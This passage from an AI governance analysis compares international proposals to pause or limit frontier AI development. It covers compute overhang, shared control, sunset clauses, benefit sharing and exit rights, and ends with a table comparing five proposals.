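**Stored-up progress.** A pause can speed up the race that follows it, as in Gan's model. Plan A holds back software from about 2030 while the world keeps building data centres. Davidson calculates that compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. By the AI Futures Project's own estimate, each tenfold increase in compute makes a runaway period of AI-driven research about five times as fast. A year's progress could therefore take two weeks if the agreement collapsed in 2033, or 14 hours if it collapsed in 2040. Developers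 could also start using every algorithm that regulators had banned, and many more developers would have enough chips to try.

The harm a failed pause could do depends on how high the risk already was. As Forethought points out, if runaway research were already 99% likely to kill everyone, speeding it up could hardly increase the risk. But if the risk were 10% and a shortage of compute would have prevented the runaway, a failed pause could be much worse than no pause.

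Davidson would rather stop building chips and let software advance slowly. Governments could add hardware later if that proved safer, but would find it very hard to scrap thousands of valuable data centres. One drawback is that software leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do. Another is that developers need more compute to use large models that reason in readable text, which are easier to supervise than more efficient models that don't. Scher and colleagues note that without chips and chip factories, a country might need a decade or more to break out of a ban, but they chose to leave the chips in place so that people could keep using today's AI.

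### Shared control, expiry dates, benefits and exits

Requiring several parties to agree before anyone can act prevents any one of them from abusing the system, but it also lets a cheat's ally block punishment. Scher and colleagues mention two options they left out of their draft. The United States and China could each hold an off-switch for the other's chips, or chips could need regular permission from several countries to keep working. Both would make punishment faster, but governments could also use them as economic weapons. Adding members complicates Plan A's version, because the United States would have to trust China to destroy any European data centres that China could reach and the United States could not.

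An expiry date, or sunset clause, would force an authority to justify its powers again every few years. The draft treaty has no end date, so either the United States or China could keep the ban in force for ever by refusing to amend it. But if both sides expect a race to begin when the limits expire, say on 1 January 2032, they will spend 2031 preparing for it, and some of the preparations will look like cheating. A safer clause would relax the limits in steps, for example by doubling the permitted size of training runs each year, and keep the inspectors in place until the last step.

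Benefit sharing gives weaker countries a reason to join an agreement and stay in it. Plan A, as Buteau describes it in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, would auction permits for automation and pay citizens a dividend from the proceeds. Countries that host data centres would receive payments, jobs and a share in the new economy. Published algorithms would also help newcomers, but only those that could afford the chips. A country with neither chips nor data centres would need a guaranteed share of the income, and that guarantee would be worth little if it depended on an annual vote in Washington or Beijing. Paying into a jointly run fund before the profits become enormous would be more credible than promising to tax AI capital later.

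Exit rights are the hardest part to design. A state will join more readily if it can leave without being worse off, but an easy exit lets it stay while the agreement suits it and leave when it is ready to race. The draft treaty allows withdrawal with 12 months' notice, but the departing state has to give up or disable its large chip clusters and can still face attack if it works towards superintelligence. Few governments would consider that a real right to leave. Plan A is fairer because it would return each side to roughly its old share of compute, but it can't undo what each side has learned, and Davidson worries that China would leave with every American algorithm.

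The table compares the terms of five proposals with the six requirements. The joint system is the one the Center on Long-Term Risk analyses.

| Requirement | Draft treaty | Sabotage threat | Plan A | Joint system | Middle-power coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | United States and China first, then all countries | Any state able to sabotage a rival | United States and China first, then others | All the competing developers | Any country may join; Europeans begin |
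| Observable limit | No training above 10²⁴ FLOP; large clusters declared | No fully automated AI research | Declared compute and published training code | One system in place of several | Frontier compute in a few secure sites |
| Penalty | Sanctions, then sabotage or military strikes | Sabotage, rising to physical attack | Destruction of both sides' exposed data centres | In the model, a party that deviates also harms itself | Loss of shared compute, then intervention by members |
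| Benefits of joining | Supervised use of chips that outsiders can't have | Some view of rivals' projects | Open algorithms; payments to host countries | A negotiated share of the project | Access to jointly developed AI |
| Revision | Technical body proposes new limits; review every three years | Continuing talks about red lines | National regulators negotiate until rules match | No procedure specified | Limits change with the technology |
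| Ending | No end date; 12 months' notice to leave | Meant to last until states can verify a more stable system | Both sides fall back on reserve chips | No procedure specified | Members keep their own means of stopping dangerous projects |
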